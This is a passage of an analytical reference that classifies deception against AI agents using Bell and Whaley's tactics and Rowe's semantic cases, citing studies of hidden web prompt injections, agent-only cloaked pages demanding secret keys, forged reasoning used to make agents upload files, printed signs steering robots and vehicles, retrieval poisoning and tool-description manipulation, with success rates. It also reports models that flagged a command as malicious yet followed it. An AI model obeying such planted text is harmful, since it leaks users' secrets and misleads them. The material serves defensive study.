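Rowe wanted to plan deceptions that would protect computers from intruders, but he found the existing lists too coarse. He thought Bell and Whaley's six tactics identified kinds of effect without explaining how a deception occurs. He judged nine methods listed by the military writers Dunnigan and Nofi too specific to military operations. These were concealment, camouflage, planted information, lies, displays, ruses, demonstrations, feints and "insight", which means outthinking the opponent. *A Taxonomy of Deception in Cyberspace* (Rowe, 2006) later gave an example of a category that was too coarse. "Mimicking" could mean an attacker posing as a system administrator, a single honeypot posing as thousands of sites, or an error message that gives a false reason for a failure, and a defender would need a different check for each.

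In their companion paper, Rowe and Rothstein scored the nine methods from 0 to 10 for their usefulness in attacking and defending computers. Ruses scored 10 for attack and 1 for defence, and lies scored the reverse. Rowe and Rothstein rated lies highly for defence because people assume that whatever a computer displays is true, so a false message that the network is down can easily put off an intruder. They gave planted disinformation only 2 for attack because software can quickly check most false statements about a computer system. They concluded that some analogies with conventional war hold but many do not.

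Some of those scores depend on what computers could do in 2004. The systems attacked then mostly executed commands, so a false paragraph on a website had little effect on them. An AI agent can read that paragraph and may spend money because of it, and software can't quickly check whether, for example, a treaty really caps the price of coffee beans. A score of 2 for planted falsehoods therefore looks far too low when the target is an AI agent.

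Rowe's own scheme uses semantic cases, a concept from linguistics. A semantic case is the role something plays in an action, such as the performer, object, tool, time or reason. He took 28 cases from earlier work in computational linguistics and added four: the general type of the action, the larger activity it belongs to, the conditions it requires and the performer's ability to carry it out. He claimed that every deception changes how the target perceives at least one of these 32 cases. Rowe and Rothstein apply the scheme to the Trojan Horse, with which the Greeks misrepresented the purpose of a gift, what came with it and whether the war was over.

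Rowe discarded 11 cases as irrelevant to an attacker dealing with a computer, which left 21. He dropped the beneficiary because he assumed that the attacker always benefits, and the recipient because only two parties are involved. He scored what remained from 0 to 10, as in this selection:

| What the deception misrepresents | Attack | Defence | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency | 10 | 8 | Swamping a computer, or an intruder, with requests |
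| Accompaniment | 9 | 6 | Hiding malicious code in useful software |
| Object | 8 | 5 | Making an important target look unimportant |
| Performer | 4 | 0 | Posing as a legitimate user |
| Purpose | 3 | 7 | Giving a false reason for requesting information |
| Effect | 3 | 10 | Lying about what a command did |
| Cause | 1 | 9 | Falsely claiming to be unable to do something |

Rowe says that the numbers came from "expert-systems methodology", which in practice means structured expert judgment, and he suggests that surveys or experiments could refine them. His table has 20 rows because it leaves out purpose, while the companion paper's has all 21. For the 2006 version, Rowe counted how often each deception appeared in 314 articles from a newsletter on computer risks, and combined the counts with a report on attack trends and his own estimates. The scores are informed opinion, and they changed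 a good deal between versions. A later chapter, *Deception in Cyber-Attacks*, has 23 categories and puts deception about the performer first, although it had scored only 4 out of 10 in 2004.

Rowe and Rothstein also built the scores into a formula for choosing between defensive deceptions:

T₁ × T₂ × S × (P × B − (1 − P) × C)

T₁ and T₂ are the scores from the two lists, and S is how well the deception suits the occasion. P is the probability that the user is malicious, B the benefit of deceiving a malicious user and C the cost of deceiving an innocent one. In their example, a system pretends to be down when a possibly malicious user tries to transfer a file. With P at 0.2, B at 10 and C at 1, the result is 10 × 8 × 10 × 1.2, or 960. The expression in brackets is ordinary cost-benefit reasoning, by which the lie is worth telling once P exceeds 1/11. The three factors in front of it are judgments,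 so the total of 960 is much less precise than it looks.

The part of Rowe's work that carries over best is the practice of asking what each deception is about. Some of the cases he discarded become important again when the target is an AI agent. An assistant that makes payments needs to know who will receive the money, so a dishonest seller has a reason to lie about the beneficiary. Rowe used that case again in 2006 to describe a phishing email that appears to come from PayPal and asks for a password. He found deceptions about who sent the message, who would benefit, why it asked for the password, and what site the link led to.

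### Software as the target of military deception

A 2005 experiment tested whether software could recognise a feint. The US defence research agency DARPA was developing RAID, a program that predicted enemy movements in simulated city battles. The same commander fought each scenario twice, once with RAID's predictions and once with those of a four-person staff of experienced soldiers. Across the games, the enemy players knowingly attempted nine feints. *Reading the Mind of the Enemy* (Ownby and Kott, 2006) reports that the software identified four of them and the human staff three.

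A difference of one feint is far too small to rank software above people, and Ownby and Kott acknowledge that it isn't statistically significant. They also give no count of false alarms, and a program that labelled every movement a feint would have caught all nine. The conditions were also artificial. Both sides could always see the location, strength and movement of every unit, whereas a real feint often works because the defender can't see where the main force has gone.

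The wargame is more useful as evidence about the category itself. The enemy players did not know whether they faced the software or the staff, and they said in interviews afterwards that they could not tell. They could plan and carry out a feint without knowing which of the two would interpret it.

Armed forces now plan to deceive AI systems. Defense One's *To China's war planners, AI is just another thing to deceive* describes a Chinese doctrine of "counter-AI warfare" that targets an opponent's data, algorithms and computing power. Against data, Chinese planners propose coatings and transmitters that give a vehicle the radar, heat and vibration profile of a different one, which Bell and Whaley would call repackaging. Against algorithms, they propose inputs designed to exploit a model's weak points. Against computing power, they propose electronic noise, cyberattacks and physical strikes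 on data centres. The doctrine covers more than deception, since destroying a data centre doesn't deceive anyone. Electronic noise counts as deception if it blurs what the system perceives, but not if it only puts the system out of action.

In a night exercise in the Gobi Desert, the defending side set out decoy guns and imitated the signatures of real units. The attackers' sensors and AI-assisted targeting mistook the decoys for real units, and the attackers revealed their own positions by firing on them. They lost more than half of their firing units. This explanation comes from the winning commander, who didn't separate the AI's errors from those of the people using it. Defense One also reports that the Chinese military trains its officers to notice when their own AI is wrong and overrule it.

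In a 2020 article for The Forge, an Australian defence website, Jacob Simpson proposed similar methods against AI that fuses intelligence reports and flags unusual activity. If such a system treats a jump in transport flights as a sign of an attack, the attacker could keep the number of flights just below the level that triggers a warning. The attacker could instead raise activity gradually until the system learned to treat it as normal, a form of conditioning much like the German radar jamming of 1942 as R. V. Jones remembered it. Simpson also hoped that a single successful deception might permanently damage an enemy's trust in its own AI. He was giving his own view, not Australian policy, and reported no test.

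Geist and Blumenthal (2019), in *Military Deception: AI's Killer App?*, put more weight on confusion. They imagined "fog of war machines", automated planners that would fill a battlefield with signals neither software nor human analysts could interpret. They illustrated the idea with a computer-generated picture that looks like a room at first glance but contains no recognisable object. Their account was also a forecast. These plans show that military planners find the old categories usable against machines, but most concern systems that classify sensor data, so they are weak evidence about agents that read and write text.

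### How consistently can people apply the categories?

Ahn, Kim and colleagues (2026) applied Whaley's version of the six tactics to deception by AI agents in *Lies We Can See*. They built a three-dimensional version of the game Among Us, in which two hidden "imposters" try to eliminate six crewmates without being found out. Two of the researchers reviewed the records of 48 games and identified 23 kinds of deceptive act, such as pretending to do a task or inventing an alibi. Each kind was then assigned one of Whaley's six labels.

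The two researchers agreed well on which acts occurred and when, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.792 (0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement). A language model doing the same job reached 0.709 against the human coding. Neither figure measures whether two people would choose the same Whaley label for an act. As a further check, a doctoral student who had not seen the list of 23 acts worked through five games and devised a separate list of 16 categories. Eight of the 23 acts had an exact counterpart on the student's list, and most of the others were merged or partly covered.

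The Whaley labels themselves look less stable. Ahn and colleagues use stalking a victim as an example of both repackaging and mimicking in their definitions, but list it under mimicking. They use a meeting called to cause disruption as an example of dazzling in one place and classify it as decoying in another. They file all eight kinds of outright false statement under inventing, including false accusations, even though their definition of decoying covers framing another player. Bell and Whaley had the same trouble with the Q-boat. Giving each deception a single label hides these overlaps, so a workable rule needs to allow a second label and state how to choose between them.

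### The coding rule

The rule for the rest of the classification combines Bell and Whaley's categories with Rowe's question about what is false. The combination is this reference's own, and nobody has yet measured how often two people applying it would agree. An attack qualifies if it meets the test above, meaning that the agent's response would have made sense had the false input been true, and if the response serves the deceiver. The coder then records four things:

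1. **Who is the target?** This is whoever makes the decision that the deceiver wants to influence. It may be the agent, another agent or a human overseer.
2. **What is the falsehood about?** The coder states it in a sentence. It may concern the world, or the source and authority of a message.
3. **Which conduit carries it?** Examples are a web page, a tool result and a memory entry.
4. **Which categories apply?** The primary category is the tactic that the attack could least do without. A secondary category records another tactic that supports it, if there is one.

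Attacks are coded by how the attacker designed them, because the same attack may succeed against one model and fail against another. Terms such as "feint" or "ambiguity-increasing" are added where they describe something the six tactics don't cover.

Suppose a glove seller adds a paragraph to its product page that imitates the buying company's own purchasing instructions. In it, the seller directs the company's AI assistant to order from this seller, falsely claiming that the usual supplier's safety certificate has lapsed. If the company had written the paragraph and the certificate had lapsed, placing the order would have been right. The seller also profits from the order, so the attack qualifies as deception.

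The assistant is the target if it can place orders by itself. If a manager has to approve each purchase, the manager is the target and the assistant is a filter that the story must pass through. A web page is the conduit for two falsehoods, one about who wrote the paragraph and one about the certificate.

The coder finds the primary category by removing each falsehood in turn. Without the imitation, the paragraph is only a seller's claim about a competitor, which a careful assistant would check. If only the story about the certificate is removed, the paragraph is still an order that appears to come from the company. The attack depends more on the imitation, so its primary category is mimicking and its secondary category is inventing.

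A small change in the design can reverse this. The seller might drop the imitation and just publish the false claim about the certificate, hoping that the assistant will save it in its notes and avoid the usual supplier next month. The primary category is then inventing, with no mimicking, and the claim passes through two conduits, the web page and then the assistant's memory.

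## Which attacks work by hiding something real from the agent?

Bell and Whaley's three tactics for hiding something real are masking (keeping it from notice), repackaging (disguising it) and dazzling (confusing the target about its details). Researchers who study attacks on AI mostly use other terms, so the classifications here are inferences from Bell and Whaley's definitions.

### Masking objects from cameras

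An agent that checks stock through a warehouse camera may depend on an object detector, a program that draws boxes around things it recognises. The detector proposes many boxes, gives each a confidence score and discards duplicates. It misses a person if every box around them scores too low. An attacker can cause this with an adversarial patch, a printed pattern that software has adjusted to lower the scores. *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models* (2026) describes a patch that also shifts the boxes and disrupts the removal of duplicates.

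A printed patch from 2019, 40 centimetres square, cut the detector YOLOv2's average precision at finding people from 100% to 25.5%, according to *Budget-Aware Adaptive Adversarial Patches for Black-Box Object Detection* (2026). The patch had to be worn on the torso. Such patches can stop working when the detector changes. *VFACamou* (2026), a study of clothing that hides its wearer, gives an earlier method called AdvYolo a score of 47.78% against YOLOv8 but only 0.12% against YOLOv9. Another method, UV-Attack, scored from 5% to 57.5% against YOLOv9 in the same comparison.

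A patch also covers part of whatever it is stuck to, which can make an attack look more effective than it is. In *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception*, Shrestha, Mahima and Perera (2026) compared roof decals they had designed to hide vehicles from drones with control decals of the same size. Much of the apparent success against detectors came from having any object on the roof at all. A physical test with printed decals detected no effect, but it could not rule out a success rate of up to 13.3%, a range that includes the 12.1% found in simulation. Shrestha and colleagues also traced which parts of an image supported the model's decision. The decal weakened the evidence for the vehicle beneath it and did not draw the model's attention to itself, so it fits masking better than decoying.

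Other patches do attract attention. *A Unified Evaluation Framework of Physical Adversarial Robustness* (2026) covers vision-language models, which handle images and text together and can draw a box around a person described in words. Under attack, a model may draw no box, or draw it on the patch or somewhere else. Only a missing box is plain masking. A box on the patch is closer to decoying, because the patch has diverted the model from the person.

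Masking has worked far less well on finished products. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tested published sticker attacks on stop and speed limit signs against four car models from leading US brands. Of 30 combinations of sign, attack and car, two worked reliably and 28 had no effect, an overall success rate of 6.67%. The original papers had averaged 51.6%.

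Wang and colleagues think one major reason is that the cars remember. Once a car has recognised a sign, it stores the sign until it has driven past. A hiding attack therefore has to succeed at every moment when the car might recognise the sign, while a false sign has to succeed only once. As a simplified illustration, suppose the car takes n independent looks and the attack fools it on each look with probability p. The chances of overall success are then:

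- hiding a real sign: pⁿ
- showing a false sign: 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If an agent looks 20 times, a hiding attack that works 90% of the time on each look has about a 12% chance of working on all of them. A false sign that works on 10% of looks has about an 88% chance of working at least once. For the same reason, hiding is less effective against an agent that keeps notes. If the purchasing assistant recorded a glove recall in March, the supplier gains little by hiding the recall notice in April.

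### Withholding true information

A website can mask information more simply, by leaving it out of the copy it sends to an agent. Every program that requests a page gives a name, such as Chrome or ChatGPT-User, and the site can respond differently to each. Chen, Chen and Karray (2026), in *Agent-Targeted Cloaking on the Web*, requested the same pages under 16 names within a minute or two. They also requested each page repeatedly as Chrome to measure how much it changed on its own. Of 4,705 popular sites, 21% refused ChatGPT-User and 5% sent it altered content.

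Most of these refusals are denial in the military sense, since the agent receives an error and can tell that it doesn't have the page. Many sites also seem to be turning away impostors. When Chen and colleagues imitated Anthropic's page-fetching service, 180 pages refused them, but the real service, which sites can recognise by its network address, received 77% of those pages. The user can still be misinformed if the agent answers anyway. In tests with six open-weight models, answers based on a refusal notice differed materially from answers based on the real page 83 to 100 percentage points more often than answers based on two ordinary copies of a page differed from each other.

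A shortened page is a better example of masking, because the agent has no sign that text is missing. For example, a supplier might send agents a glove catalogue without its recall notice. In the same tests, shortened pages changed the models' answers 61 to 78 points more often than ordinary variation did. However, few sites seem to single out AI agents this way. Between 3.2% and 4.6% of sites altered pages in some way for the AI names, compared with 2.9% for an unknown research bot.

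True information can also remain available but go unread. If a supplier fills the first page of search results with its own material, a critical test report on the third page is masked without anyone altering it. Position within a document matters too. Franklin and colleagues cite research from 2024 in which models used information less well when it was in the middle of a long input than at the beginning or end. That finding concerns older models and may not hold for current ones. Even without an attacker, agents can reject a true claim because its author hedged it.

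Some publishers openly ask language models to favor them. Chen and colleagues found about 70 sites that made such requests in an llms.txt file, a public file for language models. The sites asked models to describe them in a certain way, prefer certain pages of theirs over outside sources, or recommend certain products of theirs. These requests can affect the user much as deception does, although an open request isn't deception. Models did what the requests asked more often when they could read them than when they couldn't, even after a warning that retrieved text was untrusted.

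### Text hidden from people

Hidden web text reverses the usual pattern of masking, because the agent reads the text and people can't see it. A web page reaches the browser as HTML, a mixture of text and layout code. The browser doesn't display comments or the descriptions meant for search engines, and a page's author can make other text transparent or the same colour as the background. An agent that reads the HTML receives all of this text.

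In *Decoding Latent Attack Surfaces in LLMs*, Verma and Yadav (2025) built 282 web pages, half of them containing a hidden instruction, and had two models summarise them. One hidden instruction got the model to write like a pirate. The instructions altered 41 of 140 summaries by Llama 4 Scout (29%) and 22 of 140 by Gemma 9B (16%). Franklin and colleagues cite the study as 280 pages with 15 to 29% of summaries altered, but those rates apply only to the pages with hidden instructions. All the successful attacks used four of the eight hiding methods: page descriptions, comments, transparent text and hidden scripts.

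Hidden commands from real websites have had less effect. In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues (2026) searched 1.2 billion web addresses and two databases of internet servers for typical wordings of injected commands. After checking the matches, they confirmed about 15,400 commands on 11,700 pages, and 87% were invisible to human visitors. Thousands were defensive, telling AI systems not to reuse personal data or copyrighted text, or trying to expose bots. About 1,500 promoted a product, source or person.

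Khodayari and colleagues then asked 13 models to summarise 100 of these pages, supplying each page in four forms. This gave 5,200 runs.

| What the model received | Followed the injected command | Error instead of a usable answer |
|---|---|---|
| Plain text extracted from the page | 3.9% | 0.7% |
| HTML code | 1.1% | 20.3% |
| Snapshot of the page as displayed | 1.1% | 3.5% |
| Complete server response | 0.2% | 25.8% |

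Plain text was the most dangerous form because the conversion removed the signs that someone had hidden the command. HTML includes the styling that makes text transparent or one pixel high, so a model can detect that a command was hidden from people. The lower rates for HTML and complete responses are also partly due to the many runs that failed before producing an answer. Closed-source models followed only 0.6% of the commands and explicitly pointed out 25.1% of them. In six runs, a model identified the command as malicious but still followed it.

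Converting documents creates the same problem. Franklin and colleagues describe a 2025 study of AI-assisted peer review in which scientific papers contained instructions hidden as white or tiny text. The instructions remained in the text after conversion from PDF, and the models then recommended acceptance more often.

A hidden command has two targets, so the coding rule gives it two entries. It counts as mimicking for the agent, which receives a forged order, and as masking for the human, because hiding the order keeps them from spotting it and distrusting the agent's answer. In Khodayari and colleagues' study, site operators had placed 78% of the commands on their own pages, so the person who doesn't see the command is usually a visitor or the agent's user.

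### Pages served only to agents

A site can also send agents a different page from the one people see, so a person who checks the same address finds nothing wrong, even in the code. Zychlinski (2025) tested this in *A Whole New World* on a coding assistant looking for technical documentation. People who opened the page saw the documentation, while the assistant saw a demand to log in with a secret key stored on the user's computer. The attack worked on all three models tested: Claude 4 Sonnet, GPT-5 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Zychlinski doesn't report how many times the attack was tried on each model, and newer models have since replaced all three.

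Popular websites rarely do anything similar. Chen and colleagues found only four sites with text addressed to AI systems that was missing from the browser's copy. Three offered documentation for coding agents or an introduction for AI readers. The fourth, a major news publisher, added a bank's advertising to the agents' copy. The count is a lower bound, and popular sites may not resemble sites built to attack agents.

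The publisher's details match those of TIME magazine, which began serving advertisements to AI agents on 28 July 2026. In *TIME Is Serving AI Bots a Different Website, With Ads Built In*, Schmalbach (2026) requested the same TIME article under different names. Chrome received about 303,000 bytes, and Anthropic's ClaudeBot received about 13,400 bytes of simply formatted text. The agents' copy of another page, a list of inventions, included questions and answers that promoted Ally Bank under a "sponsored" label and did not appear in the human version.

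Perplexity, an AI search company that licenses TIME's articles, called the advertisements deceptive. TIME's chief operating officer, Mark Howard, disagreed. In an interview for The Media Copilot's *What TIME learned from a month of selling ads to bots* (2026), he called the format the most transparent way to give a crawler the information. The label supports Howard's claim where the agent is concerned, because it identifies the text as advertising.

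If the agent repeats the bank's description without the label, however, the user may mistake it for an independent finding and can't trace it by opening the page. The interviewer asked why a model that can separate the advertisement from the article wouldn't throw the advertisement away. If agents did, the bank would get little for its money. Whether the practice counts as masking therefore depends largely on whether TIME and its advertisers expect agents to use the text and drop the label.

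### Repackaging harmful things as harmless

The packaging for an agent's tools and add-ons is usually the developer's description. The agent may choose a tool from those few sentences without reading the code. A malicious developer could offer the purchasing assistant a currency converter that gives correct exchange rates but also copies every supplier contract to an outside server. The description would be accurate but leave out the copying. This helps explain why Zhan and colleagues rated the risk highest for agents that pick third-party tools by their descriptions. Tools that are harmless when the agent adopts them but turn harmful later are attacks over time.

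Repackaging and mimicking are as hard to separate here as they were for the Q-boat. The converter is mainly repackaging because the attack depends on concealing what a real, working tool does. If the developer copied the name and appearance of a well-known converter, the attack would depend more on imitation, and its primary category would be mimicking.

Zychlinski's documentation page is a small tested case of repackaging. The harmful request for a secret key looked like a routine login step, and using the key would have been reasonable if the login had been genuine. The site then provided the documentation, so the assistant could finish its task and the user had no obvious reason to suspect anything. The page included instructions for retrieving the key, which Zychlinski thought made it look more suspicious, but all three models complied. The attack also mimics a real login page and masks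 everything from the user by serving agents a separate page.

Attackers can also disguise harmful instructions. Franklin and colleagues describe presenting them as teaching material, a hypothetical case or a security test to get them past safety filters and models that check other models' work. Repackaging fits this attack well because the full text is visible to the checker and only its purpose is disguised.

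An attacker can disguise an entire model. *One Token Embedding Is Enough to Deadlock Your Large Reasoning Model* (2025) describes an attacker who plants a backdoor, a hidden response to a secret trigger, in an open-weight model and then releases the model publicly. If a cloud company unknowingly installs it, the attacker can use the trigger to make the model reason endlessly and disrupt the service for other customers. The disguise fools the person who chose the model, and the attack alters the model itself rather than what an agent is shown.

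A 2022 article from the U.S. Naval Institute proposes repackaging ships to fool image-recognition software. A model might learn from photographs that destroyers have grey hulls and that container ships are black, blue or green, so repainting a destroyer could make the model classify it as a container ship. A disguise for a machine needs to change only the features that the model relies on, so a human lookout might still recognise the ship at once. The article reports no test of this idea.

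### Dazzling with too much to process

The Allies' dazzle paint in the First World War helped to conceal ships. According to the U.S. Naval Institute, the paint also made it harder for a submarine's crew to judge a ship's angle and work out where to aim, so they could miss a ship they had seen.

A supplier could similarly obscure a failed safety test that it has to disclose. It might put the result in a 900-page file with several genuine summaries that appear to contradict one another. The purchasing assistant would know that a test had taken place but might not be able to tell whether the product passed. A forged pass certificate would instead belong under showing the false.

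Material like this exploits limits on how much text a model's context can hold and how much time and money the agent's owner will spend on a task. In the experiment by Khodayari and colleagues, runs that supplied pages as HTML or as complete server responses often failed because the pages were too long for some models, even though no attacker was trying to cause this. Across all four forms, the error rate was 16.2% for small models and 3.9% for closed-source ones. Length alone is therefore likely to work less well against models with larger contexts.

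Many website owners want to disrupt AI systems. About 8,500 of the commands in the same study were for garbage output, such as random numbers or excessive text. One command, to return a fixed phrase indefinitely, appeared on 1,018 hosts. These commands are meant to overload the system, but they work by giving orders, so their primary category is mimicking if the agent misidentifies their source.

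More recent attacks aim at the limit on time and money. A reasoning model works through intermediate steps before it answers, and each step takes time and computing power. The slowdown attack in *OverThink* (2025) adds decoy problems to public text so that a model reading it also works on them. *OTora* (2026) extends the idea to agents that use tools. The attacker gets the agent to open an outside source, then supplies material that requires lengthy reasoning. The attack is designed to leave the final answer correct, but the answer may arrive after the deadline or cost more than the owner allows.

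This kind of attack succeeds if it delays or paralyzes the agent, even if the agent forms no false belief about its task. Suppose a seller's page keeps the purchasing assistant busy until a rival's discount expires. The seller benefits even if the assistant has recorded every price correctly. An evaluator who checks only the final answer would find nothing wrong, so the test also has to measure time, cost and unfinished tasks. Ambiguity-increasing deception has a similar result, in that a commander puts off a decision while waiting for better information, but the cause can differ because an agent may be slow without being in doubt.

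Of the three hiding tactics, dazzling fits least well. A decoy problem counts as deception if the agent works on it as part of its task, because the effort would have been reasonable if the problem had mattered. But decoying describes that attack at least as well, because the problem draws effort away from the real work. A file that only overruns the context is closer to jamming and isn't deception. The supplier's contradictory summaries best match Bell and Whaley's definition of dazzling. Attacks that leave the agent's answer correct don't test whether an agent can sort out such contradictions.

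## Which attacks work by showing the agent something false?

A supplier that wants the purchasing assistant's order can show it something false. Bell and Whaley divide showing into mimicking (copying something real), inventing (creating something that didn't exist) and decoying (drawing attention to an alternative). The classifications in this section are again inferences from the definitions.

### Imitating a trusted speaker

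A battalion that doubts an order can telephone headquarters, but a language model usually has only the text in its context to go on, and it gives little weight to the labels that mark who is speaking. Ye and colleagues took user messages from 200 real conversations and relabelled them as tool results. In four open models, their probe gave the text a 76% to 88% probability of being the user's and never more than a 20% probability of being a tool's. The models identified the speaker mainly by how the message sounded, which anyone can copy.

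An attack can also work by simply claiming that its text came from the user. Ye and colleagues put one planted command into 212 different framings, 24% of which made this claim. They then ranked the framings by how strongly the model's internal activity registered the command as the user's, and every framing in the top 5% made the claim. Models larger than the four tested may be better at telling speakers apart.

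An attacker can also impersonate the model. Reasoning models act on the conclusions of their own intermediate steps, so they are unusually likely to follow text that sounds like those steps. Ye and colleagues asked agents to summarise a web page containing a planted command to upload a secret file. A fake user command alone succeeded in 0% to 2% of attempts against all but one model, where it succeeded in 26%. Adding forged reasoning raised the success rate to between 56% and 70% for every model. In a related test in a chat setting, absurd justifications worked almost as often as plausible ones (60% against 63%), which suggests that the models were not checking the argument at all. The nearest military equivalent would be slipping a page into a general's notebook. The attack still counts as mimicking because it copies features of something real.

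Less evidence exists about attackers who pose as other agents. Franklin and colleagues describe Sybil attacks, in which one party creates many false identities to sway a group's decision. For example, a glove seller might run five agents that pretend to represent buyers and all recommend its gloves. Franklin and colleagues regard attacks on groups of agents as a more theoretical threat than injected commands.

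### Printed signs for robots and vehicles

Outsiders can also send an agent forged orders through its camera, because vision-language models read any text in a picture. Samarakoon, Muthugala and colleagues (2026), in *Physical Prompt Injection against VLM Planners for Robotic Manipulation*, tested this on a robot that sorts plastic fruit and vegetables into coloured baskets. They placed one of 20 printed notes on the table, photographed the scene and asked three models to plan the robot's next move. The results table shows how often the plan matched what the note's author wanted, averaged over three wordings of the operator's command.

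| Type of note | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Qwen3-VL-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| A plain label, such as one marking a collection point | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| A new sorting rule | 6.7% | 12.7% | 2.0% |
| An order in the name of the system, an operator or a safety rule | 72.2% | 70.0% | 10.7% |
| A contradiction of the command, with no claimed author | 29.1% | 34.9% | 7.3% |
| All 20 notes | 27.0% | 29.4% | 5.0% |

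The jump in success for notes that claimed authority supports classifying them as mimicking. However, one unsigned note that only forbade the correct basket succeeded 67% of the time across the three models. The models may have assumed the operator wrote it, or they may obey any order they can read, which would be a failure of discipline rather than a deception. Notes that gave new sorting rules worked only when the operator's command had also stated a rule, apparently because the note then had a rule to replace.

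The models mentioned the note in their reasoning in 99.9% of the successful attacks, so the attacks did not depend on the models overlooking it. GPT-4o complied with 76.7% of the notes it mentioned, and Qwen with 20.7%.

These models planned from photographs of a table, and no robot arm carried out the plans. *CHAI* (Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues, 2025) went further by using a small robotic vehicle with another vehicle directly in its path. Given photographs from the vehicle's camera, GPT-4o wrongly decided to drive on in 4.3% of cases when there was no sign. A printed sign telling it to proceed raised that to 87.8% when placed on the obstacle and 92.5% when placed to one side. For InternVL, a smaller open model, the rate rose from 17.4% without a sign to 54.3% with the sign on the obstacle and 42.1% with it to one side. In one case GPT-4o identified that moving forward could cause a collision,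 then interpreted the sign as meaning that it was safe. The commercial cars that ignored nearly all sticker attacks were finished products with their own sign recognition, so neither result is strong evidence about the other.

In simulations, Burbano and colleagues also used signs to mislead a drone that had to choose between an empty rooftop and a crowded one for an emergency landing. Wording mattered more than appearance. Signs with optimised colours but poorly chosen words succeeded 6.3% of the time, compared with 25.5% for well-chosen words in plain colours and 72.8% for well-chosen words in optimised colours. Signs in Chinese and Spanish could also steer a simulated car. A bystander who can't read the sign has no reason to object to it, so a sign that deceives the model by mimicking can also hide the attack from people, which is masking.

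In a third experiment, a drone searched for a Santa Cruz police car. When Burbano and colleagues digitally added the police department's name to a civilian car, GPT-4o identified it as the police car in about nine out of ten images, up from none before the change. The primary category is mimicking, since the attack depends on copying a police marking. Decoying is secondary, because the false car draws the drone away from the real one.

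Misleading text also affects models that only have to recognise objects. *Not What You Asked For* (2026), a study of household robots, cites a benchmark in which such text lowered the accuracy of 99 vision-language models by an average of 26%. But the text has to be legible. *Physical Prompt Injection Attacks on Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that success dropped sharply when the text was tiny or rotated by 45 degrees. Attacks may also work less well through a camera than through a web page. According to *Reading Between the Pixels* (2026), attacks in plain text were about five times as effective against GPT-4o as the same attacks in images, and about twice as effective against Claude, but Qwen3-VL and Mistral showed little difference.

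### Planting false evidence

An attacker can use inventing without forging authority. For example, a supplier can write a report of a test that never took place and get it into a collection that the assistant searches. The search system typically turns the question and every document into lists of numbers, which are close together for texts on similar subjects. It then passes the five or ten documents closest to the question to the model.

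*ToxicRAG* (2026), which plants one document per question, identifies two conditions for success. The search system must retrieve the document, and the model must adopt its claim. The chance of success is therefore roughly

P(success) ≈ P(retrieved) × P(adopted, if retrieved).

The number of honest documents affects only the first term. One false report among millions of honest documents can succeed if it matches the question better than nearly all of them, because the model sees only the closest matches.

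The best-known version of this attack is PoisonedRAG, from 2024. Each of its planted texts had one part that matched the question and another that stated the false answer as fact. *Architecture Matters* (Korn, 2026) reports that five such texts per question produced the false answer more than 90% of the time. But the systems tested retrieved only five documents, so the attacker could supply everything the model read. Korn points out that the experiment therefore doesn't test whether a model can weigh conflicting evidence. A later attack, CorruptRAG, planted only one text and still had a 95% success rate on a standard set of questions.

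Korn tested single-document attacks on newer systems, all built on GPT-5-mini, with 921 questions and about 2.7 million Wikipedia passages. A simple system retrieved an ordinary false passage for about 61.5% of questions and gave the false answer in 52.1% of those cases. Multiplying these rates gives 32% as the share of questions that meet both conditions, close to the measured success rate of 32.8%. The system retrieved the CorruptRAG passage almost every time, and the success rate rose to 83%.

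Better ranking explains only part of that rise. The CorruptRAG passage also included claims that many older sources were wrong and that the latest data confirmed its answer. Deception planners would call the genuine documents competing observables, because they contradict the attacker's story. The planted passage can't remove them, so it makes them look out of date. The attack's primary category is inventing. Its secondary category is repackaging, because it disguises sound evidence as stale.

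CorruptRAG's success rate varied widely with the design of the system. Counting only questions that a system answered correctly without the attack, CorruptRAG fooled the simple system 81.9% of the time. The rate was 43.8% for an agent that could run further searches and 24.4% for a system that wrote code to sift through all the passages on a topic. That last system typically had about 2,600 passages to compare with the false one, so its advantage may come from the amount of genuine evidence, the way it reasons, or both.

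More searching helps only if the agent does it. In *Synthetic Web*, Shah and Ozgur (2026) built four artificial internets with 15,476 articles about invented people and events, so that models could not answer from memory. They placed one false article at the top of the first search results. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 65.1% to 18.2%, although several accurate articles supported the right answer and it could search and read for up to 100 rounds. Agents rarely searched further when sources disagreed and remained confident in their wrong answers.

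Shah and Ozgur gave the false article its top position, which a real attacker would have to earn or buy. *Is Deep Research Reliable?*, a 2026 study of agents that write research reports, similarly placed misleading sources in the agents' search pool to avoid contaminating the public web. It therefore doesn't show how easily agents would find such sources there. Attackers would likely use pages that anyone can edit. *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* (2026) reports that sites with user-written content supplied 17% to 23% of the addresses that three open research agents retrieved, and 12.1% of citations in commercial systems. An attacker can't predict the agent's exact searches, but for many topics the same few pages keep turning up.

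In tests on 2024 models by Zhan and colleagues, false text written as neutral news misled agents 54.8% of the time, compared with 42.4% for a formal academic style and 36.9% for rumour. One poisoned passage in ten produced a 40.2% error rate, three produced 55.8%, and five added little more. *RAGSentinel* (2026), which proposes a defence, points out that attackers control the wording, so they can polish it to pass a filter that examines only wording. A false entry in an agent's long-term memory exploits the same two conditions, but it can stay there much longer before the right question comes up.

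### Drawing the agent's choice

Agents often choose tools based on descriptions written by the tools' developers, so a single boast in a description can work as a decoy. In *Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs are Unreliable* (2025), adding a sentence that called a tool the most effective for its purpose made GPT-4.1 and Qwen2.5-7B use it over seven times as often as an identical tool without the sentence.

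Sneh, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *ToolTweak*, used a program to make a tool more appealing to agents. It rewrote the tool's name and description, checked how often an agent chose it over four similar tools, and repeated this for ten rounds. With five equivalent tools, each should be chosen about 20% of the time. The rewritten tool reached 81.6% with DeepSeek and 34.0% with Llama 3.1. A fixed promotional text that also claimed 100,000 users and the trust of OpenAI got the tool chosen even more often on five of the six models, reaching 89.5% with Grok 3 Mini. Those claims were false, so this version also involves inventing.

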